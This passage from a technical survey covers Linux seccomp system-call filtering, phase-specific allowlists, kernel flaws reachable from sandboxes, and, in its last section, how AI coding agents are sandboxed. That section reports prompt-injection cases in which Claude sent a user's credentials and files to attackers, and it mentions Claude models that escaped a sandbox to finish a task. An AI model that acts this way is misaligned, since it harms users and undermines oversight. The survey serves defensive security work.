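| Redis | 90 | 82 |

Nginx lost only seven calls, but one was "execve", which attackers rely on to start a shell. The researchers also collected shellcode, the code attackers run after taking over a program, and generated 1,726 variants. Apache's serving filter broke 1,466 of them, compared with 1,097 for its whole-life list. The serving filter did worst against shellcode that works on files, since a web server has to open files while serving.

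The serving filters also blocked 13 kernel flaws that the whole-life lists had not blocked in some or all of the servers. Eleven of the 13 involve "execve", so most of this gain came from removing that call.

### Finding the main loop in a compiled program

*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to programs without source code and removed the need for someone to name the starting function. Because servers handle requests in a loop, SysPart looks for that loop. It lists all the loops in the machine code, runs the server and measures how long each thread spends in each outermost loop. It treats the longest-running one as the thread's main loop and inserts the code that installs the filter just before that loop.

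In Memcached, SysPart found six such loops besides the one that handles requests. Each needs its own filter, or a hijacked thread could make forbidden calls through an unfiltered loop.

Rajagopalan and colleagues also found mistakes in the 2020 tool, and its developers confirmed them. When Bind shuts down, it leaves its serving function and calls "epoll_ctl" to clean up. The 2020 filter didn't include that call, so the server crashed. Ghavamnia's group had tested each server with 100 requests, which don't run the shutdown code. The 2020 tool also ignored libraries that a server loads while running, such as Apache's encryption module, which needs 14 additional calls.

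Working without source code made SysPart's lists about 8% longer on average than those from a corrected version of the 2020 tool, but it weakened protection by more than that. SysPart couldn't rule out "execve" for Apache or Nginx because it can't follow function pointers stored in global memory. Its Apache filter stopped 53% of 535 shellcode samples, while the source-based filter stopped 84%.

### A filter that remembers the phase

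Both methods allow more calls during startup than startup needs. Stacked seccomp filters can only get stricter, so the startup filter must also permit every call the server will need later. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposed letting programs use seccomp filters written in eBPF, which can keep data from one system call to the next. A single filter could then record the current phase in a variable. At the end of startup, the program makes a dummy system call with the number −1, and the filter updates the variable and switches to the list of calls allowed while serving.

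They count 71 system calls that Apache needs during startup and 83 while serving, with 47 needed in both phases. With stacked filters, the startup list must include the calls for both phases, which makes 71 + 83 − 47 = 107. With an eBPF filter, it contains only the 71 startup calls, a reduction of 33.6%. Memcached had the largest reduction of the six servers, at 55.4%. These cuts protect a server less than cuts of the same size in the serving phase would, since few attackers can reach it while it starts.

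A container launcher installs its filter and then calls "execve" to start the application, so the filter has to permit "execve" for as long as the container runs. An eBPF filter could use stored data to count calls and permit "execve" only once. It could also make one call wait for another to finish, which would block attacks on a kernel flaw that two simultaneous calls can trigger.

The added flexibility had almost no effect on speed. A very simple system call took about 332 processor cycles under an eBPF filter and 329 under an optimized classic one. A supervising process can also track phases, but consulting it raised the time to about 15,000 cycles.

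### Why mainline Linux kept classic BPF

Developers had often asked for eBPF in seccomp, as Corbet noted in *eBPF seccomp() filters* (2021), but security concerns had held it back. In May 2021, Zhu (2021), in *[RFC PATCH bpf-next seccomp 00/12] eBPF seccomp filters*, sent kernel developers patches to add it and listed phase-specific filtering among the uses.

In the discussion that followed, Lutomirski (2021) generally favored the eBPF language but doubted that filters should store data, and doubted even more that they should read a process's memory. He argued that seccomp was simple enough for people to understand its code and worked for programs without any privileges, while eBPF had no adequate permission model for such programs.

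Cook (2021) called the lack of a plan for unprivileged eBPF "the blocker". He also found 59 fixes to security-related flaws in eBPF in the kernel's history from 2017 to 2020, which he considered far too many for something a sandbox depends on. A filter could refuse the "bpf" call to keep attackers away from this code, but then a container launcher inside the sandbox couldn't install its own eBPF filters.

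The objection is strong because seccomp exists partly to keep untrusted programs away from complicated kernel code. Supporters responded with a version that only administrators could use, first in a proposal to the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference and then as an option in the 2023 design. That would have been enough for most container systems, but the patches never entered mainline Linux. When Hill-Daniel (2026) proposed an unrelated change to seccomp in June 2026, Cook still wanted to add complexity only if it was absolutely needed.

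### SysComb's state graph

*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by leaving seccomp alone. A privileged program loads SysComb's eBPF code into an unmodified kernel, version 6.6 or later, and applies it from outside to an unmodified server.

SysComb divides a program's run into states, each with its own allowlist. A state graph records which states can follow which. SysComb builds it as follows:

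1. The developer names the transition points, the places in the code where a new state begins. In a sample policy for Nginx, the only one is the function "ngx_master_process_cycle".
2. SysComb places a uprobe at each point. This is a kernel tracing feature that runs an eBPF program whenever a thread reaches a given address. The program's file stays as it was.
3. The developer runs the server's tests. SysComb keeps track of each thread's current state and adds every call the thread makes to that state's list.
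4. It also records every move from one state to another, and these moves become the arrows in the graph.

When SysComb later enforces the lists, it looks up the thread's state on each system call and checks whether the call is on that state's list. If not, it can log the call, return an error or kill the thread. The kernel could already have begun the call before a kill signal takes effect, so SysComb also makes the call fail. A new thread starts in its parent's state.

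### Copying later calls back

The developer can choose between two strategies, named "seccomp-like" and "least-privilege". Suppose an invented server moves through four states in order and never goes back:

| State | Calls it makes | Least-privilege list | Seccomp-like list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | openat, read, bind, listen | 4 calls | 9 calls |
| Listen | accept4, clone | 2 calls | 7 calls |
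| Serve | read, openat, write | 3 calls | 5 calls |
| Cleanup | unlink, exit_group | 2 calls | 2 calls |

Under the seccomp-like strategy, the server can lose permissions but never gain them, as with stacked seccomp filters. Cleanup needs "unlink", so the earlier states Startup, Listen and Serve must permit it too. SysComb works backward from the last state and adds each state's calls to the allowlists of the states that lead to it. If a thread can move back and forth between two states, both get the combined list.

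Under the least-privilege strategy, each state permits only the calls recorded in it, so a move to a new state can add permissions. An attacker who hijacks a thread in Serve could try to gain "clone" by jumping to the code where Listen begins and triggering the uprobe. SysComb prevents this by checking every move against the graph. The graph has no arrow from Serve to Listen, so SysComb treats the jump as an error and doesn't grant the Listen list.

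The attacker can still follow an existing arrow, so a jump from Serve to the start of Cleanup succeeds and makes "unlink" available. Over time, an attacker in Serve can therefore use the same five calls under either strategy. But under least-privilege, the attacker must give up the Serve calls before using the Cleanup calls, which can stop an attack that needs both at once.

### Results on nine servers

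Rossi and colleagues tested SysComb on the six servers from the earlier studies and on three databases, MongoDB, MySQL and PostgreSQL. They chose three transition points in each, which gave four states. The average reductions, compared with a single list for the whole run, were:

| State | Seccomp-like | Least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | none | 35.22% |
| Listen | 11.82% | 47.97% |
| Serve | 20.77% | 22.05% |
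| Cleanup | 76.34% | 76.34% |

The strategies differ most before serving begins. In the Serve state, where a server handles untrusted requests, least-privilege removes hardly any more calls than the simpler strategy. The largest reductions come in Cleanup, when the server is about to stop. Out of 535 shellcode samples, the Serve filters blocked an average of 98 more per server than the single lists did.

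Rossi and colleagues examined 45 kernel flaws that attackers exploit through particular system calls. For each flaw, they counted how many of the nine servers' lists left out a call needed to trigger it. They report that the Serve lists gave better protection than the single lists for 17 of the flaws, although the counts in their appendix show an improvement for 18.

An improvement means that the filter blocked the call on at least one more server. One flaw in "socket" went from no protected servers to one, and four flaws in "setsockopt" went from one to three. None of the improvements protected more than six of the nine servers. Thirteen other flaws needed no phase-specific filter, because the single lists already blocked them on every server. The result doesn't come from running attacks, and because the 45 flaws are a selection, it doesn't show what share of all kernel flaws SysComb would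 stop.

There was no improvement for flaws that need only "execve", which had accounted for most of the gain in 2020. Six servers never made that call in SysComb's tests, so even their single lists left it out. A static analysis would keep "execve" on the list if some optional feature could use it.

The lists are therefore only as complete as the tests. The servers' test suites covered an average of 79.3% of each application, and SysComb did not record calls made only by the remaining fifth. Rossi and colleagues ran the suites again with the lists in force and got no errors, but these were the same tests that had produced the lists. The state graph has the same weakness, since SysComb will reject a legitimate move between states if that move never occurred during testing.

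### What SysComb requires

Any Linux program can install a seccomp filter on itself, but SysComb needs administrator rights to load its eBPF code, which it gives up before the server starts. A seccomp filter stays in force until the process ends, whereas SysComb's protection lasts only as long as its programs and tables remain in the kernel. SysComb stores them so that killing the loader doesn't remove them. The machine also needs a security module such as SELinux to stop an attacker who has gained administrator rights from changing them.

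Choosing the transition points requires knowledge of the program. SysComb reports points that the tests never reached, but it can't identify better places for them. SysPart's search for main loops could help developers choose the points in servers, and SysComb can enforce lists that other tools produce.

Programs in Python, Java or JavaScript fit the design poorly. A uprobe marks an address in compiled code, and a Python script has no compiled code of its own. A developer could attach uprobes to the interpreter's functions and examine their arguments, but this requires detailed knowledge of the interpreter. Languages with lightweight threads also fit poorly, because they run many tasks in turn on one operating-system thread and SysComb keeps only one state for that thread.

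SysComb slows some programs more than others. The call "getpid" took 166 nanoseconds without a filter, 217 with seccomp and 487 with SysComb set to refuse calls. Compared with seccomp, SysComb raised the 90th-percentile response time by less than 1% for Bind and by about 13% for Nginx, from 7.4 to 8.4 milliseconds. The operator of a busy website might well notice the Nginx increase.

### Rules about the order of events

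Within a state, SysComb's lists permit calls in any order, so they still can't express a rule such as "no network traffic after reading a private file". *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a system for writing such rules. BPFence translates each rule into a small state machine that runs in the kernel as eBPF code, and Galletta proved that the translation preserves the rule's meaning. The rule language separates events that the kernel can block from those it can only observe, so an administrator can't write a rule that relies on blocking an event the kernel detects too late. Galletta tried BPFence on seven cases based on real attack patterns.

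## Escapes through permitted kernel interfaces

Even a list that changes as a program runs has to permit some calls in every phase, and the kernel code behind those calls has flaws too. To reach a flaw, an attacker who controls a process has to make one request or several in a particular order, and often more than one combination works. A filter puts the flaw out of reach only if it refuses at least one request in every working combination. Docker's engineers had this problem with Copy Fail, because a program that couldn't create an AF_ALG socket through "socket" could still create one through "socketcall".

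Some kernel code runs without any system call. When a program touches a page of its memory that isn't loaded, the processor interrupts the program and the kernel supplies the page. The filter doesn't run in this case, so no allowlist can remove that code from the attack surface.

### One call number, many features

A 2012 Chromium Blog post used the example of "vmsplice", a rarely needed call that connects a program's memory to a pipe, to illustrate the case for filtering. Chrome's renderers don't need it, so the filter can refuse it. This works well for a feature with its own call number, but not for one that kernel developers add as an option to a permitted call.

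In August 2025, Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, described on the Project Zero blog two system calls that Chrome's filter once permitted without checking their flags. The first, "pipe2", creates a pipe, but one of its flags creates a notification pipe, which behaves very differently and only carries messages from the kernel's keyring. The second, "memfd_create", creates a file that exists only in memory, and one of its flags stores the file in unusually large memory pages, a feature mainly for databases and other server programs that use a lot of memory. A hijacked renderer could therefore use both features. In Horn's experience, such side features often have more bugs than the main feature that the filter's developers meant to permit.

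The kernel code that a system call runs depends on its flags, the object it acts on, and earlier calls. For example, `read` on a socket runs different code depending on whether the socket is empty, full or in some unusual state that the program itself created. A seccomp filter can check many flags, but not the object or the earlier calls.

### The socket feature behind CVE-2025-38236

Chrome's renderers need UNIX domain sockets, which carry data between processes on the same machine. Since Linux 5.15, released in 2021, a sender can use the MSG_OOB flag to mark a single byte as "out of band", which lets the recipient read it ahead of everything else in the queue. According to Horn, almost nothing uses the feature except Oracle products, and in 2024 kernel developers discussed removing it. Every kernel built with UNIX sockets included it until that December, when the developers added a build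 option to leave it out.

Chrome never used the MSG_OOB flag. Its filter permitted the calls that send and receive data but didn't check their flags, so a hijacked renderer could pass it anyway.

The flaw is a *use-after-free*, in which the kernel releases a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it. If the kernel later uses the pointer, it accesses whatever now occupies that memory, which may be data an attacker put there. Here, the socket kept a separate pointer to the message containing the out-of-band byte. The code that cleared used messages out of the queue relied on a wrong assumption about their order, so with some arrangements of the queue it released the message but left the pointer in place.

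Kernel developers introduced the flaw while fixing a much smaller problem noticed in mid-2024, where a read could wrongly report the end of the data. The fix created two closely related memory flaws. Google's automated kernel tester, syzbot, found one about two months later, and the developers fixed it. Horn found the other by reading the code in June 2025.

The first flaw took six system calls to trigger and the second took eight. Syzbot chains calls more or less at random, so its chance of finding the right sequence falls exponentially with the sequence's length. A seccomp filter can't detect the sequence either.

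The Linux fix changed how the kernel clears used messages so the dangerous arrangement can no longer arise. Versions with the fix include Linux 6.12.36 and 6.15.5, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-28356* (2025).

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38236*, any local user who can create a pair of UNIX sockets could trigger the flaw. Red Hat was confident only that an attacker could crash the kernel, and considered control over the kernel's memory a possibility. Horn confirmed that possibility by gaining the ability to change kernel memory from code running inside a Chrome renderer on Debian. He demonstrated it by altering the text the system uses to identify itself. A real attacker would first need another flaw to take over the renderer, but could then escape the sandbox with this kernel flaw alone, without attacking the browser process or any other broker.

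### Refusing one flag

Chrome's developers responded by blocking messages with MSG_OOB in renderers, which can still send ordinary ones.

A rule that blocks a single flag is a small blocklist inside the allowlist, so like any blocklist it doesn't cover flags added later. To allow only listed flags instead, the developers would have to know every flag that Chrome and its libraries use, and renderers could crash if they missed one.

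Chromium already takes this stricter approach with several calls. The rules in Chromium (2013), the project's source file for argument checks, permit only three flags for "pipe2", which excludes notification pipes. They also restrict "mmap" to a list of flags that omits the one for large memory pages, and they restrict the part of "fcntl" that changes how an open file behaves to listed flags. In a comment in the file, the developers say they don't want to allow flags "with a history of trouble". The tests in Chromium (2014) include a newer rule that crashes a process if it asks "memfd_create" for large pages.

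### A refusal with no effect

On 64-bit PCs, Chromium's renderer policy blocks "getcpu", which returns the number of the processor core a thread is running on. Horn needed this number because the kernel keeps some of its data separately for each core, and he got it without making the call.

The C library normally reads the current processor's number from a small area of the program's own memory, which the kernel keeps up to date. The library registers this area through a call named "rseq". According to Chromium's *Linux sandbox*, the developers permit "rseq" because the GNU C library calls it whenever a thread starts. If the area isn't available, the library uses the vDSO, the kernel-supplied code in every process, which gets the number directly from the processor. Refusing "getcpu" therefore stops a renderer from reaching the kernel code behind that call, but the renderer can still get the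 number.

### Would a tighter list have helped?

Four other flaws that attackers could reach through permitted calls had different causes, and a stricter filter would have helped against some more than others.

The "futex" system call puts a thread to sleep until another thread wakes it. Most locks in multithreaded Linux programs depend on it, so Chrome's sandbox has to allow it. Its second argument selects an operation, and some operations implement priority inheritance, in which a thread that holds a lock temporarily gets the priority of the most urgent thread waiting for it. In 2014, Chrome's filter permitted "futex" so broadly that a renderer could reach a flaw in the priority-inheritance code.

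On June 4, 2014, *Linux sandbox* (jln, 2014) banned one priority-inheritance operation that Chrome didn't use. Its description doesn't mention a flaw, but the date and operation match CVE-2014-3153, a serious futex flaw that became public that month. The rule has since become an allowlist that includes priority-inheritance operations only in versions of Chromium built to use them. If the original filter had worked this way, it would have blocked access to the flaw.

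**Waitid, 2017.** A process uses "waitid" to wait for a child process and find out how it ended. The kernel writes the result to a memory address that the process supplies, so it has to check that the address isn't in kernel memory. In Linux 4.13, developers switched "waitid" to a faster way of writing that leaves this check to the surrounding code, but forgot to add it there. A process could therefore make the kernel overwrite kernel memory.

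*Exploiting CVE-2017-5123 with full protections. SMEP, SMAP, and the Chrome Sandbox!* describes how Salls found a flaw in the "waitid" system call and used it to escape from Chrome's sandbox. Salls considers Chrome's filter fairly effective because most kernel flaws are in calls it blocks, but many seccomp filters permit "waitid". Renderers can create threads but not child processes, so they should have no children to wait for, which suggests that Chrome's developers could have blocked the call.

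They could also have allowed the call but refused any address in the kernel's part of memory, since a filter receives the address itself. But nobody had a reason to write such a rule, because the kernel was supposed to make the same check.

**Copy Fail**, a flaw in AF_ALG sockets disclosed in 2026, comes from an optimization that developers added to the kernel's encryption code in 2017, according to a write-up shared by Schaumann (2026) in *CVE-2026-31431*. SecWest's *Copy Fail Mitigation* reports that the flaw affected kernels from version 4.14 through April 2026 and that the fix removes the optimization. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* records that attackers were exploiting the flaw by May 1, two days after its disclosure.

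Checking the socket family helps here because few programs need AF_ALG. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* recommends blocking these sockets in untrusted containers, even before an administrator can update the kernel. Container developers could have added that rule years earlier.

**UNIX socket clean-up, 2026.** CVE-2026-80521 is another use-after-free in UNIX sockets, this time in the kernel's garbage collector for them rather than in an obscure option. Programs can send each other open descriptors over these sockets, including descriptors for other sockets. The collector finds and closes sockets that are still in transit but that no process can ever receive.

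In *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, Whittaker (2026) reports that a program in a standard container can reach the kernel vulnerability through ordinary operations. Kernel developers had fixed it on August 6, but Ubuntu's main kernels were still vulnerable when the security firm DepthFirst published a working attack on September 22.

A tighter allowlist would hardly have helped, because many programs need local sockets, and some, including Chrome, also need to pass descriptors over them. A filter can't block only the messages that carry descriptors, because "sendmsg" takes the descriptors from a structure in memory, which the filter can't read. Some programs could do without the sockets, though. About ten years ago, a Mozilla developer noticed that Firefox's crash reporter used a pair of sockets only to send one byte, and that a pipe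 would work just as well.

| Flaw | What the filter permitted | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| futex, 2014 | every important operation of a necessary call | a list of permitted operations |
| waitid, 2017 | a call that renderers probably didn't need | leaving the call out |
| MSG_OOB, 2025 | every flag of necessary calls | a check on the flags |
| Copy Fail, 2026 | nearly every type of socket | a check on the socket family, including through "socketcall" |
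| UNIX socket clean-up, 2026 | ordinary use of local sockets | only refusing sockets that many programs need |

Developers would have had to write these rules before anyone knew of the flaws, without the hindsight that makes them look easy. The practical test for blocking a feature is whether the program uses it, which a developer can find out without knowing where the next flaw will be. With that test, developers could have blocked every flaw in the table except the last.

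### Are well-used kernel paths safer?

If rarely used kernel features have more flaws, a sandbox could protect the kernel by restricting programs to commonly used code. Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Lock-in-Pop*.

Li and colleagues recorded which lines of the Linux kernel ran during everyday work and called these lines the "popular paths". Two students used programs from the 50 most popular packages of Debian 7.0 for a total of 20 hours, and used the test system as their ordinary desktop computer for a week. The researchers then collected 40 severe kernel flaws from a public database and looked up which lines developers had changed to fix each one.

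The popular paths made up 12.4% of the kernel. If the 40 flaws were spread evenly, about five would have been in those paths, but only one was. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0015), though its size is uncertain with so few flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of flaws in popular code runs from 0.2% to 52.5% of the rate elsewhere.

Two older rules of thumb, that old code is safer and that device drivers are especially bad, worked less well on the same flaws. Each of five code age groups contained a substantial number of flaws, and drivers contained four of the 40, roughly in proportion to their 8.9% share of the code.

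Li and colleagues attribute the result to testing, since somebody is likely to notice when a line of code goes wrong if many different programs run it every day. But the study counts only flaws that people had found and reported. If researchers search obscure code more eagerly, popular code will look safer than it is. The popular paths also reflect how two students used a desktop computer, and a database server would have produced a different set.

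A seccomp filter can't precisely confine a program to the popular paths through the kernel. The students' programs ran parts of 32 source files that contained flaws but reached only one of the flaws, so safe and dangerous lines are often in the same file. To stay on the popular paths, the team built Lind, which carries out most of a program's system calls in its own code, as gVisor does. Lind uses the real kernel only through 33 basic functions with common flags.

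The team then tried to reach 35 known flaws in Linux 3.14.1 from inside Lind and three other systems:

| System | Flaws reached | Kernel lines reached | Lines outside the popular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXC containers | 12 | 127,300 | 56,400 |
| Docker containers | 8 | 119,000 | 49,500 |
| Graphene | 8 | 95,500 | 33,300 |
| Lind | 1 | 70,300 | 0 |

Graphene also handles many calls in its own code and passed only 50 different system calls to the kernel. The Docker version in the test didn't filter calls by default. Yet Graphene reached about 80% as many kernel lines as Docker and the same number of flaws, so cutting the number of calls reduced the attack surface far less than the figure of 50 suggests.

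Graphene's developers let programs use rare flags with common calls. One flaw, CVE-2015-5706, was reachable in Graphene, Docker and LXC through a flag of "open" that creates an unnamed temporary file. Lind blocked that flag. The only flaw Lind didn't block was in the code behind "mmap", a call it has to pass to the kernel because only the kernel can provide memory.

The counts of flaws reached are probably too low. For 26 of the 35 flaws, Li and colleagues had no program that triggered them, so they made a million random attempts at each system call and checked whether the faulty lines ran. Random calls can easily miss a line. Graphene reached four flaws that Docker didn't, even though Docker refused almost nothing. The test reached the 2014 futex flaw, also one of the 35, on plain Linux but in none of the four systems, although programs in an unfiltered Docker container could make the same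 call. Lind's count may be too low as well. The test also overstates the danger in some cases, because running a faulty line doesn't always let an attacker exploit it.

Lind was slow, partly because the team hadn't tried to make it fast. Calculating prime numbers took 6% longer, the Apache web server took about 2.7 times as long, and a simple file-copying command took more than six times as long.

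The later flaws only partly fit the theory. MSG_OOB and AF_ALG are rarely used features that programs reach through very common calls, as the theory predicts. The waitid flaw, however, was a missing check in the call's ordinary operation. Developers introduced it while rewriting working code, and a call's years of heavy use offer little assurance about code that changed recently.

### Fewer tools for the attacker

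After reaching a flaw, an attacker often still needs other kernel operations to exploit it. CVE-2025-38236 gave Horn a pointer to freed memory, but he needed many such operations to turn it into control of the machine. A filter that blocks some of them can make the attack harder even if it does nothing about the flaw itself.

The sandbox hindered Horn in several ways:

- He needed the kernel to allocate a lot of memory, but most methods were limited. The renderer could have only 4,096 files open at once and couldn't start more processes, each with its own allowance.
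- He wanted to make the kernel pause while it was copying data. Attackers often use "userfaultfd" or FUSE for this, two features that let an ordinary program supply data the kernel is waiting for. The sandbox gave him access to neither.
- Besides receiving data, one "ioctl" command would have made the kernel use the leftover pointer in a different way, but Chrome's filter refused it.
- He needed a suitable piece of kernel data to overwrite. Horn (2025), in *abusing CONFIG_RANDOMIZE_KSTACK_OFFSET to assist with exploitation*, recalls spending a lot of time on the kinds of objects that a sandboxed process can create, but he "found nothing great".

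Horn eventually found a way around each obstacle that mattered. An ordinary memory-management call delayed the kernel for up to about a second, which was long enough for his attack. He had previously argued for restricting "userfaultfd", and he now wondered whether it had been much more useful to attackers than this ordinary call. He chose to overwrite data on the kernel's stack, which holds temporary values during a system call. Debian's kernel randomizes the position of these values on each call to make attacks harder, but this made Horn's attack easier because he could already read kernel memory and could repeat a call until the values landed where he needed them.

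The "waitid" flaw shows the same pattern. Chrome's filter prevented Salls from creating child processes, and without a child to report on, "waitid" could write only zeros. Salls's attack crashed the kernel about half the time. Otherwise, it used the zeros to switch off the seccomp filter for one thread. That thread could then create child processes, which let "waitid" write other values, and Salls took full control.

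The success of both attacks doesn't prove that the restrictions were useless. Researchers publish the attacks that work, and nobody knows how many attackers gave up or needed a second flaw. Horn and Salls are also experts who chose to work on the problem. Their accounts are better evidence that a filter slows attackers down than that it will stop a determined one.

Horn used more than a dozen kernel interfaces from inside the renderer. Some are clearly needed to display web pages, but others looked to him like unnecessary attack surface. For example, his attack used two types of UNIX socket, one that carries a continuous stream and one that carries separate messages. Chromium's baseline rule for "socketpair" checks that the sockets are local but not which type they are. The filter could also check the type and refuse any that Chrome's own code doesn't use.

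## Sandboxing code written by AI agents

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model writes commands, runs them and reads the output to decide what to do next. To repair a failing test, it may search the project's files, install a package, compile a library, write a short Python script and run the tests several times. Neither the user nor the agent's developers know beforehand which commands it will run. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent's behavior as "generated, not known in advance". The methods for deriving an allowlist need a finished program to trace or analyze, but here someone has to set the rules before the program exists.

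The filter on an agent's shell has to permit every system call that any compiler, package manager or test runner might need. These tools vary greatly. gVisor's developers say their compatibility tests cover hundreds of thousands of projects in over a dozen programming languages. An allowlist for all these tools would be long, much like Docker's default profile.

The code also deserves little trust, even if the user and the agent's developers mean well. The model may misjudge a command and delete the wrong directory, or download a malicious package. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or other text that the agent reads, and the model follows them. Models also get around restrictions without being told to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

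### Allowlists for files and hosts, blocklists for system calls

The files and hosts an agent needs are easier to predict than its commands. To repair a test, it has to write to one project folder and connect to a package registry and perhaps a documentation site. Agent sandboxes therefore use allowlists for these, but most let commands make nearly any system call. Three of them compare as follows:

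| Sandbox | Where commands may write | What they may read | Where they may connect | System-call filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | the working directory | everything except denied paths | approved domains | optional, against UNIX sockets |
| Codex (OpenAI) | the workspace | almost everything | nowhere, unless the user turns the network on | blocklist |
| Sandlock | listed paths | listed paths | listed hosts and ports | blocklist |

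In the two commercial products, even the rule for reading files is closer to a blocklist.

Smaller projects also use blocklists for system calls. The source code of ai-jail, another sandbox for coding agents, describes its filter as a blocklist. Rustbox's *Seccomp Filtering* argues for a blocklist because Python updates would break an allowlist and the calls that Java makes change even between minor versions. It also says that Python makes more than 100 different calls just to import a basic module. That figure probably includes repeated calls, since starting Python usually takes only a few dozen different ones.

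These reasons don't rule out an allowlist. Docker's default profile is one, and most compilers and package managers run under it. evalbox's *Seccomp-BPF syscall filtering* describes a smaller sandbox that also checks calls against an allowlist. A blocklist is less work for a sandbox's developers, but it allows any new call the kernel adds until they block it.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine. At first it asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which most commands can run without the user's approval, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

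On Linux the sandbox uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in new namespaces with a chosen view of the file tree. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, as Chromium does. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the product's documentation, every program that a command starts has the same restrictions. Suppose the agent runs a command that downloads a package:

1. The command sends its request to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network traffic.
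2. The proxy compares the requested host name with the list of approved domains.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy forwards the request. If not, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow the connection once or approve the domain permanently.

The proxy relies on the host name the command supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved name and reach a different host. Approving a broad domain such as github.com can also let code send data out of the sandbox.

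An early version of the sandbox's open-source code mishandled empty allowlists. A policy that listed no domains should have blocked every host, but it could leave the network open, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Anthropic has fixed the bug.

Commands could use UNIX sockets to get around the proxy. Docker's control socket, for example, effectively gives a command access to the whole host. On Linux, an optional seccomp filter stops commands from creating UNIX sockets. The filter can't make exceptions for harmless sockets because it can't read a socket's name.

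Anthropic also left some deliberate gaps in the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside with the user's approval, unless an administrator has turned this option off. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

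Since commands can read most files, the network allowlist has to keep secrets from leaving the machine. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as suspicious. Under the sandbox's default rules, Claude could still have read the credentials, but the proxy would not have sent them to an unapproved server without the user's permission. Users can also deny access to their home directory and allow only the project folder inside it.

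### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies its sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's machine have no network access and can write only in the workspace (the current folder and temporary directories). They can read files almost anywhere, according to OpenAI's account of building the Windows version. OpenAI's *Sandbox* adds that version-control tools, package managers and test runners inherit the same limits.

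On Linux, bubblewrap makes the whole file tree read-only, then makes the workspace writable, then makes a few places inside the workspace read-only again. One of these is the ".git" folder, where the version-control tool Git keeps its data. Git can run scripts from this folder, so an agent that could write there might leave a script that runs outside the sandbox when the user later uses Git.

Codex also installs a seccomp filter. Zerobox, a sandboxing tool derived from Codex, contains a copy of the source code. The filter permits every call by default and returns EPERM for the listed ones. The list depends on the network setting:

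| Operation | Network off | Network through Codex's proxy | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| debug another process or access its memory | refused | refused | permitted |
| use io_uring | refused | refused | permitted |
| create a socket | UNIX sockets only | internet sockets only | any kind |
| connect a socket or accept connections | refused | permitted | permitted |

The last column has no refusals because Codex doesn't install the filter at all when the user grants unrestricted network access.

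The filter mainly enforces the network setting and does little to shrink the kernel attack surface. Unlike Docker's profile, it permits "unshare", "bpf" and the calls for the kernel's keyring. Its "socket" rule blocks the AF_ALG sockets involved in Copy Fail. But commands can still use UNIX sockets when the network is off, and the kernel code for those sockets contained both the MSG_OOB flaw and the 2026 clean-up flaw.

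Even this short list has caused problems for ordinary tools. According to a comment in the code, "recvfrom" stays permitted because a tool for checking Rust programs uses it to communicate with its child processes. Developers permitted "sendmsg" and "recvmsg" again in December 2025 so that another tool could run, according to the change history in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025). They argued that keeping dangerous file descriptors away from a process was better than relying on refusing the call. As with the calls that Janus always permitted, allowing these calls works for containment but exposes more kernel code.

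Codex users who turn on network access get unrestricted access unless they also turn on its proxy. The proxy allows only the outside domains that the user lists, and deny rules always override allow rules.

OpenAI also runs Codex on its own servers, where each task has two phases. During setup, Codex can install packages over the network and access the secrets that the user configured. Before the agent starts work, the system removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network. Like the filters that tighten when a server starts handling requests, this restricts the program at a point where its needs change predictably.

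### Why Anthropic uses three kinds of isolation

Anthropic isolates code differently in three of its products:

| Product | Where the code runs | Isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | Anthropic's servers | gVisor's user-space kernel | to protect Anthropic's systems and its customers from one another |
| Claude Code | a developer's machine | bubblewrap or Seatbelt | developers need their own files and tools, and can usually judge a request for an exception |
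| Claude Cowork, for general office work | the user's computer | a full virtual machine | many users can't judge a shell command, so the boundary has to hold without their help |

Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. The code can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside the machine. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork couldn't work if the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside.

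Cowork's virtual machine didn't prevent a leak through an approved domain. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address is on its allowlist. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account.

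Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function available there. It fixed the leak by adding a second proxy, which accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the virtual machine's own token. Permitting the "socket" or "ioctl" system call likewise grants access to every function available through that call.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software have been dependable, and that its own allowlist proxy was the part that failed. It also found that isolation prevents companies' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

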